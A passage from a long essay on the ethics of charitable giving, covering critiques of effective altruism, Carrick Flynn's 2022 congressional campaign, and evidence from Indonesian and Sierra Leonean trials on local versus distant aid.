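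John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, points out that Wenar's argument applies as much to government aid and older charities as to effective altruism. A donor who stopped funding bed nets because of it should therefore also want the American government to stop paying for them, but few people who prefer local giving go that far. Giving to an Ohio library instead will not make a Nigerian minister more accountable, except perhaps by leaving the minister without foreign help, which would harm sick children.

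The objections support giving abroad in ways that leave more control with the people affected, though it matters who gets that control. Money for a health ministry strengthens the state, as Temkin and Lechterman would like, but may also strengthen officials whom the poor resent. Cash lets each family decide for itself, but Lechterman objects that it bypasses the government, and it saves far fewer lives per dollar than nets. Villages can also run projects themselves, though trials of that approach have had mixed results. For a donor who mainly wants to prevent deaths, the best choice is probably still nets or vaccines, provided the charity works through public clinics where it can, does not hire away a clinic's only nurse, and tells donors about the people it has harmed.

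## How a movement's pursuit of money and influence can hurt outsiders

A charity can harm some people while helping others, for example by hiring away a clinic's only nurse. Ben Hoffman thinks effective altruism can also do broader harm, even when its charities work well. In a 2017 essay, he argued that people who feel responsible for the whole world will try to take control of it, at the expense of everyone with other plans for their own time and money.

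### From responsibility to control

Hoffman starts with an attitude he noticed around him, that each person is responsible for everything that happens. Someone who believes this can't easily justify small pleasures. The price of a cup of coffee could feed a poor family for a day, so buying one seems to need a justification, such as the extra work the coffee makes possible.

The same reasoning applies to other people's money. Suppose Alice gives to a charity for puppies with rare diseases, while Bob gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. An observer who wanted to do the most good would rather Bob had Alice's money. Bob should agree, even though he gains from it. He has already given up any right to keep money that could do more good elsewhere, so he has little reason to respect Alice's right to keep hers. He concludes that he should move as much of her money as he can to himself, or to someone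 whose judgment he trusts even more.

Alice's independence is now an obstacle to Bob. If he tells her everything he knows, including his doubts about bed nets, she may keep giving to the puppies. So he tells her a simple story with one striking number. Hoffman thinks that after hearing many such stories, people stop treating the numbers as information and hear only a request for money.

Bob also needs allies, and the quickest way to find them is to look for people who call themselves effective altruists. But anyone can use the name. Hoffman says one fundraiser copied the movement's language, misrepresented his results and got into one of its conferences before people shared what they knew about him. Commenters disputed this example. One said that readers of the forum LessWrong had distrusted the man from early on, and another saw no evidence that he was trying to exploit anybody.

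People with quite different aims reason like Bob and also want control first, but they can't all have it. They spend their effort on beating one another, destroy some of what they are fighting over, and lose what they could have gained by trading or dividing up the work. Even the winner then has to make decisions that other people understood better. Most contestants never get to use power for good, so Hoffman expects their effect on the world to depend on how they pursued power.

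### Counting the same money twice

If everyone who contributes to a result takes full credit for it, the same good gets counted many times. Matching donations make this mistake easy. Suppose Bob offers to give $1,000 to a malaria charity if Alice does the same, and neither would give alone. Alice and Bob can each truthfully say that their decision brings the charity $2,000. Adding their claims gives $4,000, twice what the charity receives.

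This can lead them to a worse choice. Suppose $1,000 does 10 units of good at the malaria charity, and Alice and Bob each know of another project where it would do 15. Alice accepts the match because her decision leads to 20 units of good at the malaria charity, compared with the 15 she could do by herself. Bob reasons the same way. Together they do 20 units of good when they could have done 30, because each overlooked the better use for the other's money.

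Hoffman sees a similar omission in how GiveWell presented its success. Its impact page listed the money it had moved and the visits to its website, but not what donors would otherwise have done, though he acknowledges that GiveWell's yearly report did examine this. About a quarter of the donations it influenced would otherwise have gone to other charities working in poor countries, and another quarter to charities in rich ones. For that half of the money, the gain is only the difference between the good it does at the new charity and the good it would have done at the old one. He says he criticises GiveWell because it is unusually open, and that more secretive organisations are probably worse.

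### Whether effective altruists think like this

One commenter replied that people are responsible only for what they can affect. This is true and should comfort people who feel guilty about disasters they could not have prevented. But it does little to protect Alice, because Bob can affect what she does with her money, by persuading her honestly or by misleading her.

The same commenter's stronger reply was that someone who wants the best results will usually cooperate. People tend to know their own needs better than a distant planner does, which is arguably why John Stuart Mill and many later utilitarians have also been liberals. If contests for control destroy as much value as Hoffman says, a person who cares about results has good reason to avoid them. Hoffman partly accepts this. He wants a moral theory in which outcomes and their scale still matter, but other people count as agents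 with good intentions of their own.

Another reader, who loosely identified as an effective altruist, knew nobody who held the views Hoffman described and asked him to quote specific people. Hoffman answered that nobody states these views openly but that common practices imply them, and he cited matching campaigns, exaggerated claims for favoured charities, and GiveWell's separate advice to the public and to Good Ventures. The GiveWell example is weak evidence about motives, since GiveWell gave that advice openly. One participant recalled senior members of an early AI safety institute whispering together on walks in New York and asking colleagues to keep away because their ideas were too dangerous to share. Another had never seen such behaviour among the effective altruists he knew.

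The psychological part of Hoffman's argument is therefore doubtful, but much of the rest doesn't depend on it. An organisation that judges itself by the money it raises will try to raise more, whatever its staff believe about responsibility. If it doesn't measure what non-members lose, it may not notice when their losses exceed its gains.

### When each group funds its own favourite

People can leave one another worse off without seeking control or misleading anybody. One way is free riding, which means leaving others to pay for something that one also values. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how this can happen among people who only want to do good but disagree about what is good.

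The essay imagines a utilitarian and an environmentalist with $1,000 each. Both value work on climate change. The utilitarian considers AI safety 50 percent more valuable than climate work, and the environmentalist thinks the same of nature conservation. Neither sees any real value in the other's favourite. If $1,000 of climate work counts as 1, the results are as follows, with the utilitarian's score first:

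| | Environmentalist funds climate work | Environmentalist funds conservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Utilitarian funds climate work** | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Utilitarian funds AI safety** | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The utilitarian scores half a point more by funding AI safety, whatever the environmentalist does, and the environmentalist likewise does better by funding conservation. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each funds a favourite and scores 1.5, although both would have scored 2 if they had agreed to spend everything on climate change.

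A third donor with yet another favourite, such as research on ageing, makes the loss larger. Acting separately, all three still score 1.5, but together they could score 3. (The essay puts this gain at 50 percent, though its own assumptions make it 100.)

The result depends on the favourites being only slightly better than the shared cause. If two donors each think their favourite is ten times as valuable as climate work, each scores 10 by acting alone and only 2 under the agreement. One commenter objected that effective altruists often believe in differences this large. Pooling everything would then help only if there were more than ten such donors, and the commenter could think of only about four schools of donors within the movement.

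The essay's author answered that each further gift to a cause usually does less good than the last. Suppose both donors fund their favourite causes until another dollar there does no more good, by their own values, than a dollar of climate work. If each then moves one more dollar to climate work, each loses almost nothing and gains from the other's dollar. Some agreement will therefore benefit both, but the gain may be too small to justify negotiating.

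According to the essay, effective altruists cooperate well with one another but free ride on everyone else. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, ranks problems partly by how neglected they are. This lowers the rank of climate change, which already gets a lot of money from governments and other donors. A commenter who spoke for 80,000 Hours replied that its advice does mention coordination, but admitted the organization hadn't integrated it well.

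The essay doesn't conclude that free riding is always wrong, since it may be the best response if nobody else is cooperating. Its greater concern is that the movement's ideas could weaken cooperation that already exists. It originally cited research as showing that studying economics makes people less cooperative, but after a reader pointed out that less cooperative people might choose economics, the author agreed that the evidence was inconclusive. There seems to be no direct evidence that learning about effective altruism makes people less cooperative.

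The harm in the model is also limited. The environmentalist would score 1.5 even if the utilitarian did not exist, so she has missed a possible gain without losing anything she already had. She would be worse off only if the utilitarian's spending worked against her, for example by persuading conservation donors to switch to AI safety. The essay's clearest example is two donors who fund opposite sides of the abortion debate, where one gift may cancel the other. Elections are similar, because a candidate can win only if the others lose.

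### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

In 2022, nine Democrats sought their party's nomination for Oregon's new seat in Congress. One of them, Carrick Flynn, grew up poor in the small Oregon town of Vernonia and was homeless for a time after a flood. He later studied law at Yale and worked on AI governance at Oxford. VanderHart (2022) reported in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* that Flynn had also helped write a pandemic prevention policy that became part of a White House proposal. Congress had left it out of a large spending bill, and Flynn wanted to revive it.

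That February Andrew Snyder-Beattie, his former boss at Oxford, appealed to effective altruists in *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* (2022). The sum was the most that one person could give Flynn for the primary and the general election together. Snyder-Beattie, who by then made biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, told readers to donate if they thought a win would do more good than $50 million in donations. For a gift of $5,800 to be worthwhile at that threshold, it would have to raise Flynn's chance of winning by

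5,800 / 50,000,000 ≈ 1 in 8,600

Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, so he thought a win would easily be worth that much. VanderHart notes that the appeal contained little about Oregon. The value of a win also depends on who would hold the seat otherwise. Flynn's main rival, Andrea Salinas, was a state legislator who had worked on health care and climate policy and had recently helped secure overtime pay for farmworkers (Stites and Brynelson, 2022, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*).

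Flynn's campaign had raised $830,000 by late April, mostly from outside the state. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate, spent far more. The largest, Protect Our Future, spent more than $11 million, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Much of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who lived in the Bahamas and had gone into business to give his earnings away. House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership in the House, added nearly $1 million, and total outside spending for Flynn exceeded $13 million. In the last days of the race, Protect Our Future also spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas.

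Associated Press' *'Wrong': Dem candidates blast PAC influence in new district* (2022) reports that six of Flynn's rivals jointly condemned House Majority PAC's support for him. In Willamette Week's *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn* (2022), Salem mayor Chuck Bennett said he had first heard of Flynn from a television advertisement and still didn't know who he was. A farmer said that people in his area called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds". Sal Peralta, a city commissioner in McMinnville, said that watching the year unfold had undermined his faith in democracy.

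Others liked Flynn. His old civics teacher remembered a thoughtful boy and was proud of him, and a county commissioner who had driven him through the forest found him awkward but genuine. Brian Clem, a former legislator, thought voters might have chosen Flynn if they had known his story, but might now reject him because of the money. Flynn denied that advertising explained his lead in the polls. In Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), he described himself as "extremely motivated by doing good in the world".

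Salinas won with 26,101 votes, or 36.8 percent, to Flynn's 13,052, or 18.4 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. Outside groups had spent about $1,000 for each vote Flynn received. The fear behind Willamette Week's *How Oregon's New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022) didn't come true, because voters turned down the candidate whose backers had far more money than anyone else's. But Salinas won the November general election by only 7,210 votes out of nearly 294,000, so the Democrats might have lost the seat if the attack advertisements had done lasting harm.

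FTX collapsed that same month, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers, who suffered far more than Oregon's voters did. Effective altruists condemned the fraud. Some of the movement's leading figures had already written about the danger of excusing bad means by good ends, but that did not stop Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors.

### What Flynn's supporters learned

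Most of the early conclusions were about how to win next time. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), a forum post by a donor to the campaign, advised future candidates to hold local office first, build ties to their district and vote in every election (Flynn had voted in 2 of the previous 30). Its author guessed that over 30 percent of American effective altruists would have at least a 20 percent chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their communities and practised speaking to voters. This seems far too optimistic, given that Flynn had received half as many votes as the winner despite record spending on his behalf.

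A Democratic organiser in Oregon replied below the post that fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had donated to his campaign, whereas Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from the state. Flynn's supporters also seemed to have assumed that voters would choose a candidate for his work on pandemics, when those voters needed help with many other things. The organiser thought the money would have done more for pandemic prevention if donors had used it to win over Salinas, and asked them for more humility.

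*EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* (2022) reached a similar conclusion two months later. It argued that electing effective altruists would be neutral at best and perhaps harmful, and that the movement should instead try to influence officials who don't belong to it. Persuading Salinas would have left Oregonians with a representative they had chosen. Lobbying can also give donors undue influence, but a legislator who answers to local voters has a reason to refuse requests that would hurt those voters.

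Jeff Kaufman, who had also donated to Flynn, drew a different lesson. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (jefftk, 2026), he says donors should check early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and that having won local office is a very useful sign. He now plans to make political donations his main form of giving, partly because large donors face the same legal limits on gifts to candidates as he does. He has mixed feelings about this because it takes him further from helping the world's poorest people.

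One candidate he supported was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written legislation to regulate AI and ran for a House seat in Manhattan in 2026. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that a group backed by investors in OpenAI spent more than $7 million against him, while groups partly funded by OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him. He lost to another state legislator, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Bores had the local record that Flynn lacked, but his backers still ended up in the kind of contest Hoffman described, in which each side pays to undo the other's work.

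### Trusting people because they belong

Some of Flynn's supporters knew hardly anything about him. In a recent discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalled people campaigning for him because he was an effective altruist and it seemed obviously good to have one in Congress. The participant saw this as part of a wider problem, that members of a movement founded on checking the evidence now mostly trust its leading figures instead.

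The post that began the discussion took up Hoffman's criticisms. It said that GiveWell first earned trust through careful research, and that the movement then cited the millions of dollars people gave on its advice as further proof that it deserved trust. But donors gave because they trusted the research, so the amount they gave adds little evidence that the research was right.

Endorsements can mislead in the same way. Suppose a person is twice as likely to endorse a good candidate as a bad one. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds that a candidate is good by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of the ten people are trusting the first, the odds only double. A new member who sees ten respected people make the same recommendation can't easily tell whether they reached it independently.

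The participant who had brought up Flynn also defended the habit of deference. In the movement's early days, calling oneself an effective altruist was strong evidence of good intentions and a willingness to change one's mind, enough to justify offering a stranger a couch for the night. Supporting the whole movement was like buying an index fund instead of picking stocks. This particularly suited students, who could recruit others but weren't ready to run a malaria programme. As more people adopted the name, it became weaker evidence, but people kept trusting it.

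Another defender said that people have to divide up intellectual work like any other work, so a movement like this was always going to rely on deference. This seems right, since few donors could check GiveWell's estimate of the malaria death rate in Nigeria. The defender would have liked members to rely more on prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and less on prominent individuals. However, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* reports that Flynn's supporters did consult a prediction market. They cited its roughly even odds as a sign that the race would be close, but such odds may mean only that nobody knows who will win.

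Deference is more dangerous when doubters keep quiet. During the campaign, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote that community leaders would punish anyone who said something bad about Flynn. He also objected to their praising Flynn so warmly while asking people for money. Even the post on the campaign's lessons urged others to show their drafts to fellow effective altruists before publishing, partly because outsiders were paying attention. This may prevent misunderstandings, but it also makes outsiders less likely to hear about the movement's mistakes.

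Supporters also didn't need much expertise to see that something was wrong. Campaigns must report their larger donors, and anyone who read Flynn's list could have noticed that few of them lived in Oregon.

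## When many local efforts add up and when they do not

An old idea in moral philosophy holds that the world goes best when people look after the small part of it they know, because the parts together make up the whole. Had they followed it, most of Carrick Flynn's donors would have stayed out of his race in Oregon, because they knew a good deal about pandemics but very little about the state.

A person can hold this view and still be impartial. If it is right, a librarian who leaves her money to her library does what an impartial planner would ask, and nobody needs to compare Columbus with Nigeria. Whether it is right depends on how much more neighbours know than strangers do, how unequal the places are, and how much people in one place can help people in another.

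### Why each person might keep to a small part of the world

Adam Smith put the idea in religious terms in a 1790 addition to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He wrote that the happiness of the whole universe is God's business and that human beings have "a much humbler department", the care of themselves, their families, their friends and their country. Smith noticed that people don't love their country only as a part of mankind. France had perhaps three times as many inhabitants as Britain, but nobody would call a Briton a good citizen if he always put French prosperity first for that reason. Smith thought these loyalties served mankind well because they direct each person's attention to the people he can understand and affect.

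Smith did not want people to be indifferent to foreigners, and he thought France and Britain should promote each other's farming, trade and science instead of envying them. But he believed that people could very rarely give effective help outside their own country. That was reasonable in 1790, but it is no longer true of a donor who can pay for bed nets in Nigeria from her phone. Smith also trusted God to look after whatever people left undone. Without that trust, someone has to check whether anyone is left out when people look after themselves, their families, their friends and their countries.

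John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion without relying on God. Critics of utilitarianism had complained that nobody could always act for the good of society. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of his 1861 defence of the theory, Mill replied that most good actions benefit particular people. He thought most people rarely have the chance to be "a public benefactor" and need to consider the good of society only when they do. The rest of the time, they can attend to the few people their actions affect, as long as they violate nobody's rights. Only the one person in a thousand whose actions affect society in general needs to think about its good habitually.

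Mill's exemption therefore depends on how far a person's influence reaches. If saving a life costs $4,300, someone who gives away a tenth of a $45,000 income can save about one life a year. If it costs $11,000, saving one life takes about two and a half years. By Mill's test, a large part of the population of rich countries now belongs with the one in a thousand people he did not exempt.

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who understand particular circumstances, such as a shipper who has heard of a half-empty boat. No planning office could collect such facts before they went out of date, so he thought the people on the spot should decide. Their decisions would still fit together because they could see from prices what was scarce elsewhere.

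Charity has no comparable prices. A family that can't afford a bed net does not push up the price of nets, so a donor in Columbus sees no sign of that family in her daily life. Hayek gives a good reason to let local people make many decisions, but he relies on market prices to coordinate those decisions, and prices barely reflect the needs of people without money.

Two philosophers have used the division of labour to explain why people have special duties. Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that a duty to fellow citizens is really a share of a general duty to everyone. A hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor, because patients would do worse if every doctor spent a few minutes on each of them. States look after their own citizens for the same reason. In 1991 Frank Jackson compared two plans for policing a football crowd. The officers could roam, helping wherever they saw trouble,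 or each could take one sector and get to know it. The second plan will probably protect the crowd better, even though every spectator matters equally. Jackson concluded that someone who cares about everyone may do best by concentrating on a few people.

Under both arguments, people still have duties outside their own sector. Jackson's officers help elsewhere when a colleague can't cope. Goodin thinks that when a state can't protect its people, other states must help, much as the other doctors take over when one of them falls ill. If every community gave a tenth of its income to its own members, a town where people earn $45,000 would have $4,500 per person to spend, and a village where they earn $900 would have $90. Every community would be helping its own members, but the poorest could do very little.

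### Knowledge against need

A donor who knows the recipient may still do more good per dollar than a distant donor, because she can choose the right person, the right moment and the right kind of help. Let k (no longer the constant in the income rule) be her advantage, the number of times as much good her dollar does as a dollar that simply arrives as cash. By the income rule, her gift does good in proportion to k divided by her neighbour's income, and cash sent abroad in proportion to 1 divided by the stranger's income. The local gift is better only if

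k > neighbour's income ÷ stranger's income

If the stranger earns $900 a year and the neighbour earns $15,000, k must exceed 15,000/900, or about 17. If the neighbour earns $45,000, k must exceed 50. The threshold is lower for larger gifts and higher if the alternative is a programme that does more good than cash. GiveWell's minimum standard works out at about 1.5 to 2 times as good as cash.

| What the donor could do for people who earn $900 | k needed for a neighbour on $15,000 | k needed for a neighbour on $45,000 |
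| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a small sum in cash | 17 | 50 |
| Give $1,000 in cash | 12 | 34 |
| Give a small sum to a programme at GiveWell's minimum | 25 to 33 | 75 to 100 |

Gifts based on local knowledge sometimes clear these hurdles. Suppose a donor hears that a neighbour who earns $15,000 a year will lose her job, and with it half a year's pay, unless she finds $400 to repair her car. No charity evaluator could have found this opportunity. Preventing her income from halving is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, while giving the same $400 to someone abroad who lives on $900 a year is worth ln(1,300/900), or about 0.37. The repair therefore does almost twice as much good as sending the cash abroad, and about as much as a programme at GiveWell's minimum.

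The result depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the neighbour had a one in four chance of losing the job, because she might have borrowed the money or got a lift, the expected benefit falls to 0.17 and the cash does twice as much good. Opportunities like this are also limited. A well-connected donor may hear of several in a year, but would need 2,500 to spend $1 million on them, as Snowden could have.

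Time is harder to send abroad than money. Someone who can earn $20 from an extra hour's work could give it to a person living on $900 a year. An hour spent helping a neighbour who lives on $15,000 a year would have to be worth about $333 to the neighbour to do as much good. Sitting with a frightened woman before an operation might be worth that, but mowing her lawn probably isn't. Many people can't earn money in a spare hour, though, so their help nearby may take nothing away from distant strangers.

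A defender of local giving might appeal instead to comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialise in what they do relatively well. This principle can determine who should do local work once somebody is going to do it, but not how much local work there should be. Suppose Alice's $5 would do 20 units of good abroad or 10 for a neighbour she knows, while Bob's $5 would do 20 abroad or only 1 for the same neighbour. If Bob was about to help the neighbour while Alice gave abroad, they should swap, which would raise the total from 21 units to 30. But if both gave abroad, they would do 40.

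### What Indonesian villagers know about their neighbours

Nobody has measured k for gifts between neighbours in Ohio, but experiments in Indonesia have measured something close to it. Governments in poor countries usually can't observe people's incomes, so they use houses and possessions to estimate who is poor. Villagers may know better. They can see, for example, that a family in a large house has stopped buying meat because the father is ill.

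Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government to compare three ways of identifying poor households, using one neighbourhood in each of 640 villages. The households selected would get a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. In a third of the neighbourhoods, officials went door to door recording 49 facts about each household, such as what its walls were made of and whether it had a motorbike, and used a formula to estimate its consumption from them. In another third, residents met and ranked the households from poorest to best-off by placing a card for each one along a string. In the rest, residents held the same meeting, and the formula was then applied to the households they had ranked lowest.

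The formula misclassified 30 percent of households, either paying some above the poverty line or missing some below it. The error rate for the meetings was about 3 percentage points higher, mostly because of mistakes about households near the line. The meetings may have been slightly better at finding the very poorest. The two methods tied under the income rule, because an extra dollar would have done as much good, on average, for the people chosen at the meetings as for those chosen by the formula. So the neighbours' knowledge gave a k of about 1 compared with a careful survey.

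The gain would not be very large even compared with choosing households at random. Households in the study consumed an average of about 558,000 rupiah per person a month, while those the formula chose averaged 366,000. By the income rule, a dollar does roughly 1.5 times as much good for the average chosen household as for the average household in the study. Knowing exactly who is poor would raise this figure, but living standards within a village vary too little for it to reach 17.

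These figures probably understate what the villagers knew. Villagers at the meetings treated widows as poorer than their spending implied, and seem to have considered a household's earning capacity as well as its consumption. If they were right about need, some of their apparent mistakes were improvements on judging by spending alone. The payments were also identical, so villagers could use their knowledge only to choose recipients, and not to decide what would help and when, which is much of a good neighbour's advantage.

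Local choice also led to 60 percent fewer complaints than the formula, which matters in a country where more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in an earlier cash programme because of anger over its lists. It was cheaper too, at $110 per village against $153, even counting the value of the residents' time. Alatas and colleagues checked whether local leaders were steering money to their relatives and found that leaders and their families were less likely to get on the list than equally poor households. The main weakness was fatigue. Ranking everyone took an hour and forty minutes, and the residents did better than the formula at the start of the meeting but worse by the end.

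The original trial offered households only $3, which may be too little for people to bother cheating. The Indonesian government therefore tried the method again with a programme worth almost $1,000 to each family over six years, and during the pandemic it let villages across the country choose more than 8 million households for emergency payments. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, compares the villagers' choices with those a formula would have made from fresh data. The households that villagers chose consumed about 6 percent more than the formula's choices in the original trial, 10 percent more in the larger trial and 13 percent more in the national programme. Using fresh data favours the formula, because a real government often relies on a census several years old. The villagers still strongly favoured poor households, and the higher stakes did not lead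 to a scramble for the money.

A household's members know the most about its needs. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for the research funder 3ie, describes a later trial in 600 Indonesian villages that included a method in which poor people came forward themselves. This method reached poorer recipients than the formula did and cost less to run.

None of this helps a donor in Columbus justify giving locally. The knowledge in these trials belonged to Indonesians, and a foreign donor can use it by sending money and letting a village meeting, or the families themselves, decide who gets it. Smith made a related point about the "man of system", a reformer who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that each of them can move by itself. His warning implies that donors should leave room for other people's decisions, wherever those people live.

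### What Sierra Leonean villages did with control

In community-driven development, a donor gives a village a grant and some training, and the residents choose and manage their own projects. Over the approach's first two decades, the World Bank spent $85 billion on it. Supporters hope it will produce new wells and markets, and that people who have run one project together will find it easier to run another. If they are right, local efforts would add up over time as well as across places.

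After Sierra Leone's civil war, a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) tested both hopes. Between 2005 and 2009, it gave about $5,000 each, or roughly $100 per household, to a randomly chosen half of 236 communities. Facilitators spent about six months in each one, helping residents set up a committee that had to include women and young men. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2011) reported the first results, which showed more local public goods but no lasting change in how villages raised money or made decisions, or in how far women took part.

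Critics objected that institutions change slowly, so the researchers went back in 2016. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports that the buildings had lasted. Out of a standard list of 12 facilities, such as a well, a primary school, a grain store or a latrine, communities in the programme had an average of 3.5 working, compared with 2.5 in the other communities. Their markets were also still busier, though the other communities were catching up as the national economy grew. The programme raised an index of all these outcomes by about 0.2 standard deviations, two thirds of the 2009 gain.

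The effect on institutions was statistically significant this time, but small, at about 0.06 standard deviations. In 2009, communities in the programme were about 40 percentage points more likely to have a committee, but by 2016 the difference had shrunk to 17. Residents had mostly used the committees to run the programme's projects. The programme's communities may have organised themselves slightly better during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, though the evidence is only suggestive.

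The other communities got no aid, so the experiment can't show whether villagers chose better projects than a ministry or a foreign charity would have. Casey and colleagues offer one rough comparison. Nearly half of the wells that a European donor built in Kenya in the 1980s had stopped working within a decade, while GoBifo's effect on infrastructure and markets shrank by only a third. The two programmes differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove much.

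Local control was also expensive to set up from outside. Grants made up about $590,000 of the first phase's roughly $2 million cost. In a second phase, 60 communities got another $1,300 each, less than $80,000 altogether, while the government kept staff, vehicles and offices for years at a total cost of nearly $3 million.

Before analysing the 2016 data, the researchers asked 126 people to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone, who knew the country and in many cases the programme, overestimated its effects and were consistently more optimistic than academics. Being close to a programme evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about its effects. Even residents who can see that a well works can't see what their village would have been like without the grant.

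### When favouring one's own leaves everyone worse off

People can do badly by always putting their own families first, even when they know those families best. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls such cases each-we dilemmas, because each person does what is best for her own family, but together they do worse for all their families. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but numbers make the structure easier to see. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a child and cannot communicate with each other. Each can give either 5 units of benefit to his or her own child or 8 to the other's.

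| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana helps her own child** | Ana's child 5, Ben's child 5 | Ana's child 13, Ben's child 0 |
| **Ana helps Ben's child** | Ana's child 0, Ben's child 13 | Ana's child 8, Ben's child 8 |

Ana's child gets 5 more if Ana favours her own child, whatever Ben does, and the same holds for Ben. So both parents favour their own, and each child gets 5 when both could have had 8.

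Swapping the numbers reverses the result. If Ana and Ben can each give 8 to their own child but only 5 to the other's, each child gets 8 if they favour their own, but only 5 if they help each other's. Partiality works well when people can do more good for those close to them than others could. This is true of much of family life, since few strangers could comfort a child at night as well as a parent.

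Parfit thinks cases with only two parents are rare but cases with many are common. He describes poor fishermen who are overfishing their waters. Each man's children eat slightly better if he catches all he can, whatever the others do, but if all the men do this, the stocks fall and every child eats much worse.

Something similar happens when ten parents can each contribute to a benefit that all their children share. Suppose each contribution sets the contributor's own child back by 5 and gives 1 to each of the ten children. If m parents contribute, a contributor's child gains m − 5 and the other children gain m. When all ten contribute, every child gains 5. Once six parents contribute, their own children are better off than if nobody had, but each of the six could still do better for her own child by dropping out, which would spare the child the loss of 5 and forgo a gain of only 1.

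Parfit concludes that common-sense morality should be revised. When everyone's partiality defeats its own purpose, each person should contribute if she expects enough others to do so, which in this example means five others. He makes an exception for love. In his most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save one of their own or three of the other's. Loving parents will probably save their own, so two children live instead of six. Parfit still thinks it better on the whole that parents love their children this much. He sees less excuse for governments, which should be able to stop favouring their own citizens when that would be better for the citizens of every country.

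This argument does not work against Snowden. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good for a child in Ohio and 50 for a child in Malawi, whoever gives it, and one parent in each place has a dollar to give. The children get 1 and 50 whether the parents each give to their own child or to the other's. Giving both dollars to the Malawian child raises the total to 100 but leaves the American child with nothing, so the American parent gains nothing by her own standard. Parfit says that partiality is not self-defeating just because someone could do more for other people's aims than for her own. An effective altruist who wants the American parent's dollar to go to Malawi has to defend impartiality directly.

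People who are already impartial have an easier problem. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, imagine two of them deciding whether to act. The result is worth 0 if neither acts, −10 if only one does, and 10 if both do. Each should do nothing if the other will do nothing, so they can get stuck at 0. But once each knows that the other will act, neither has a reason to back out. Impartial donors therefore mainly need to know one another's plans, whereas Ana and Ben would still be tempted to break an agreement.

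Larry Temkin, who worries about the combined effect of many gifts, thinks that impartial people can face real dilemmas too. In his example, each of 30,000 people at a reservoir sees a different child drowning. If a rescuer dives in at once, her leaking watch battery very slightly pollutes the water of a million people. If she stops to take off the watch, the child survives with brain damage. Temkin thinks a tiny burden on each of many people is better than a heavy one on a single child, so each rescuer should dive at once. But after 30,000 such dives, the water might harm each of the million people more than brain damage would have harmed each child.

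Clark and Pummer reply that this can happen only if the value of an outcome depends on what one compares it with. If every outcome has a fixed value, no rescuer could improve on the group's best possible result by acting differently. Similarly, if all the gifts to a country together do more harm than good, perhaps because its government neglects its clinics, at least one gift must have made things worse when it was added to the earlier ones. An accurate estimate for that gift would include the harm, though perhaps nobody would know which gift it was. The reply also assumes that donors agree about what is good. The utilitarian and the environmentalist who each funded a favourite cause disagreed about this, and they were as stuck as Ana and Ben.

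### Benefits that cross the town boundary

Whole communities can behave like Parfit's parents. Suppose a project costs c and is worth b to each of n communities. Together they gain from it if

nb > c

A community that considers only its own members will pay for the whole project only if its own benefit, b, exceeds the cost, c. If the cost is between b and nb, the total benefit to all n communities, the project is worth doing, but no such community will pay for it alone.

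A plant that cleans a river might cost $1 million and be worth $200,000 to each of ten towns along the bank. Its total value is $2 million, so the towns should build it, but any town that paid for it alone would lose $800,000. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $100,000 and come out $100,000 ahead. Even six towns could pay for it, at about $167,000 each, and still gain. But each of the six would rather be one of the four that pay nothing. Greater generosity within each town doesn't solve this, because donors in all ten could double what they give to their own libraries and food pantries without making the river any cleaner.

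The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that communities often escape this trap. She studied Swiss villages that had shared mountain pastures for centuries and Spanish farmers who had shared irrigation canals, with neither a private owner nor a distant government in charge. The groups that lasted tended to have clear rules about who belonged, and their members watched one another and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. In her research on American police, small departments generally patrolled as well as large ones or better, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. Ostrom therefore favoured many overlapping institutions, each about as large as the problem it deals with, so that a town can run its own library but joins with other towns to clean a river.

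Local associations can combine to form such leagues. The Hudson Institute essay on American generosity notes that the groups behind abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights had immediate, practical objectives of their own. These objectives may help explain how the groups attracted members. No chapter could change a national law by itself, so people had little reason to join for that purpose alone. But they might join for company, practical help or a say in local affairs, and so keep the larger campaign going.

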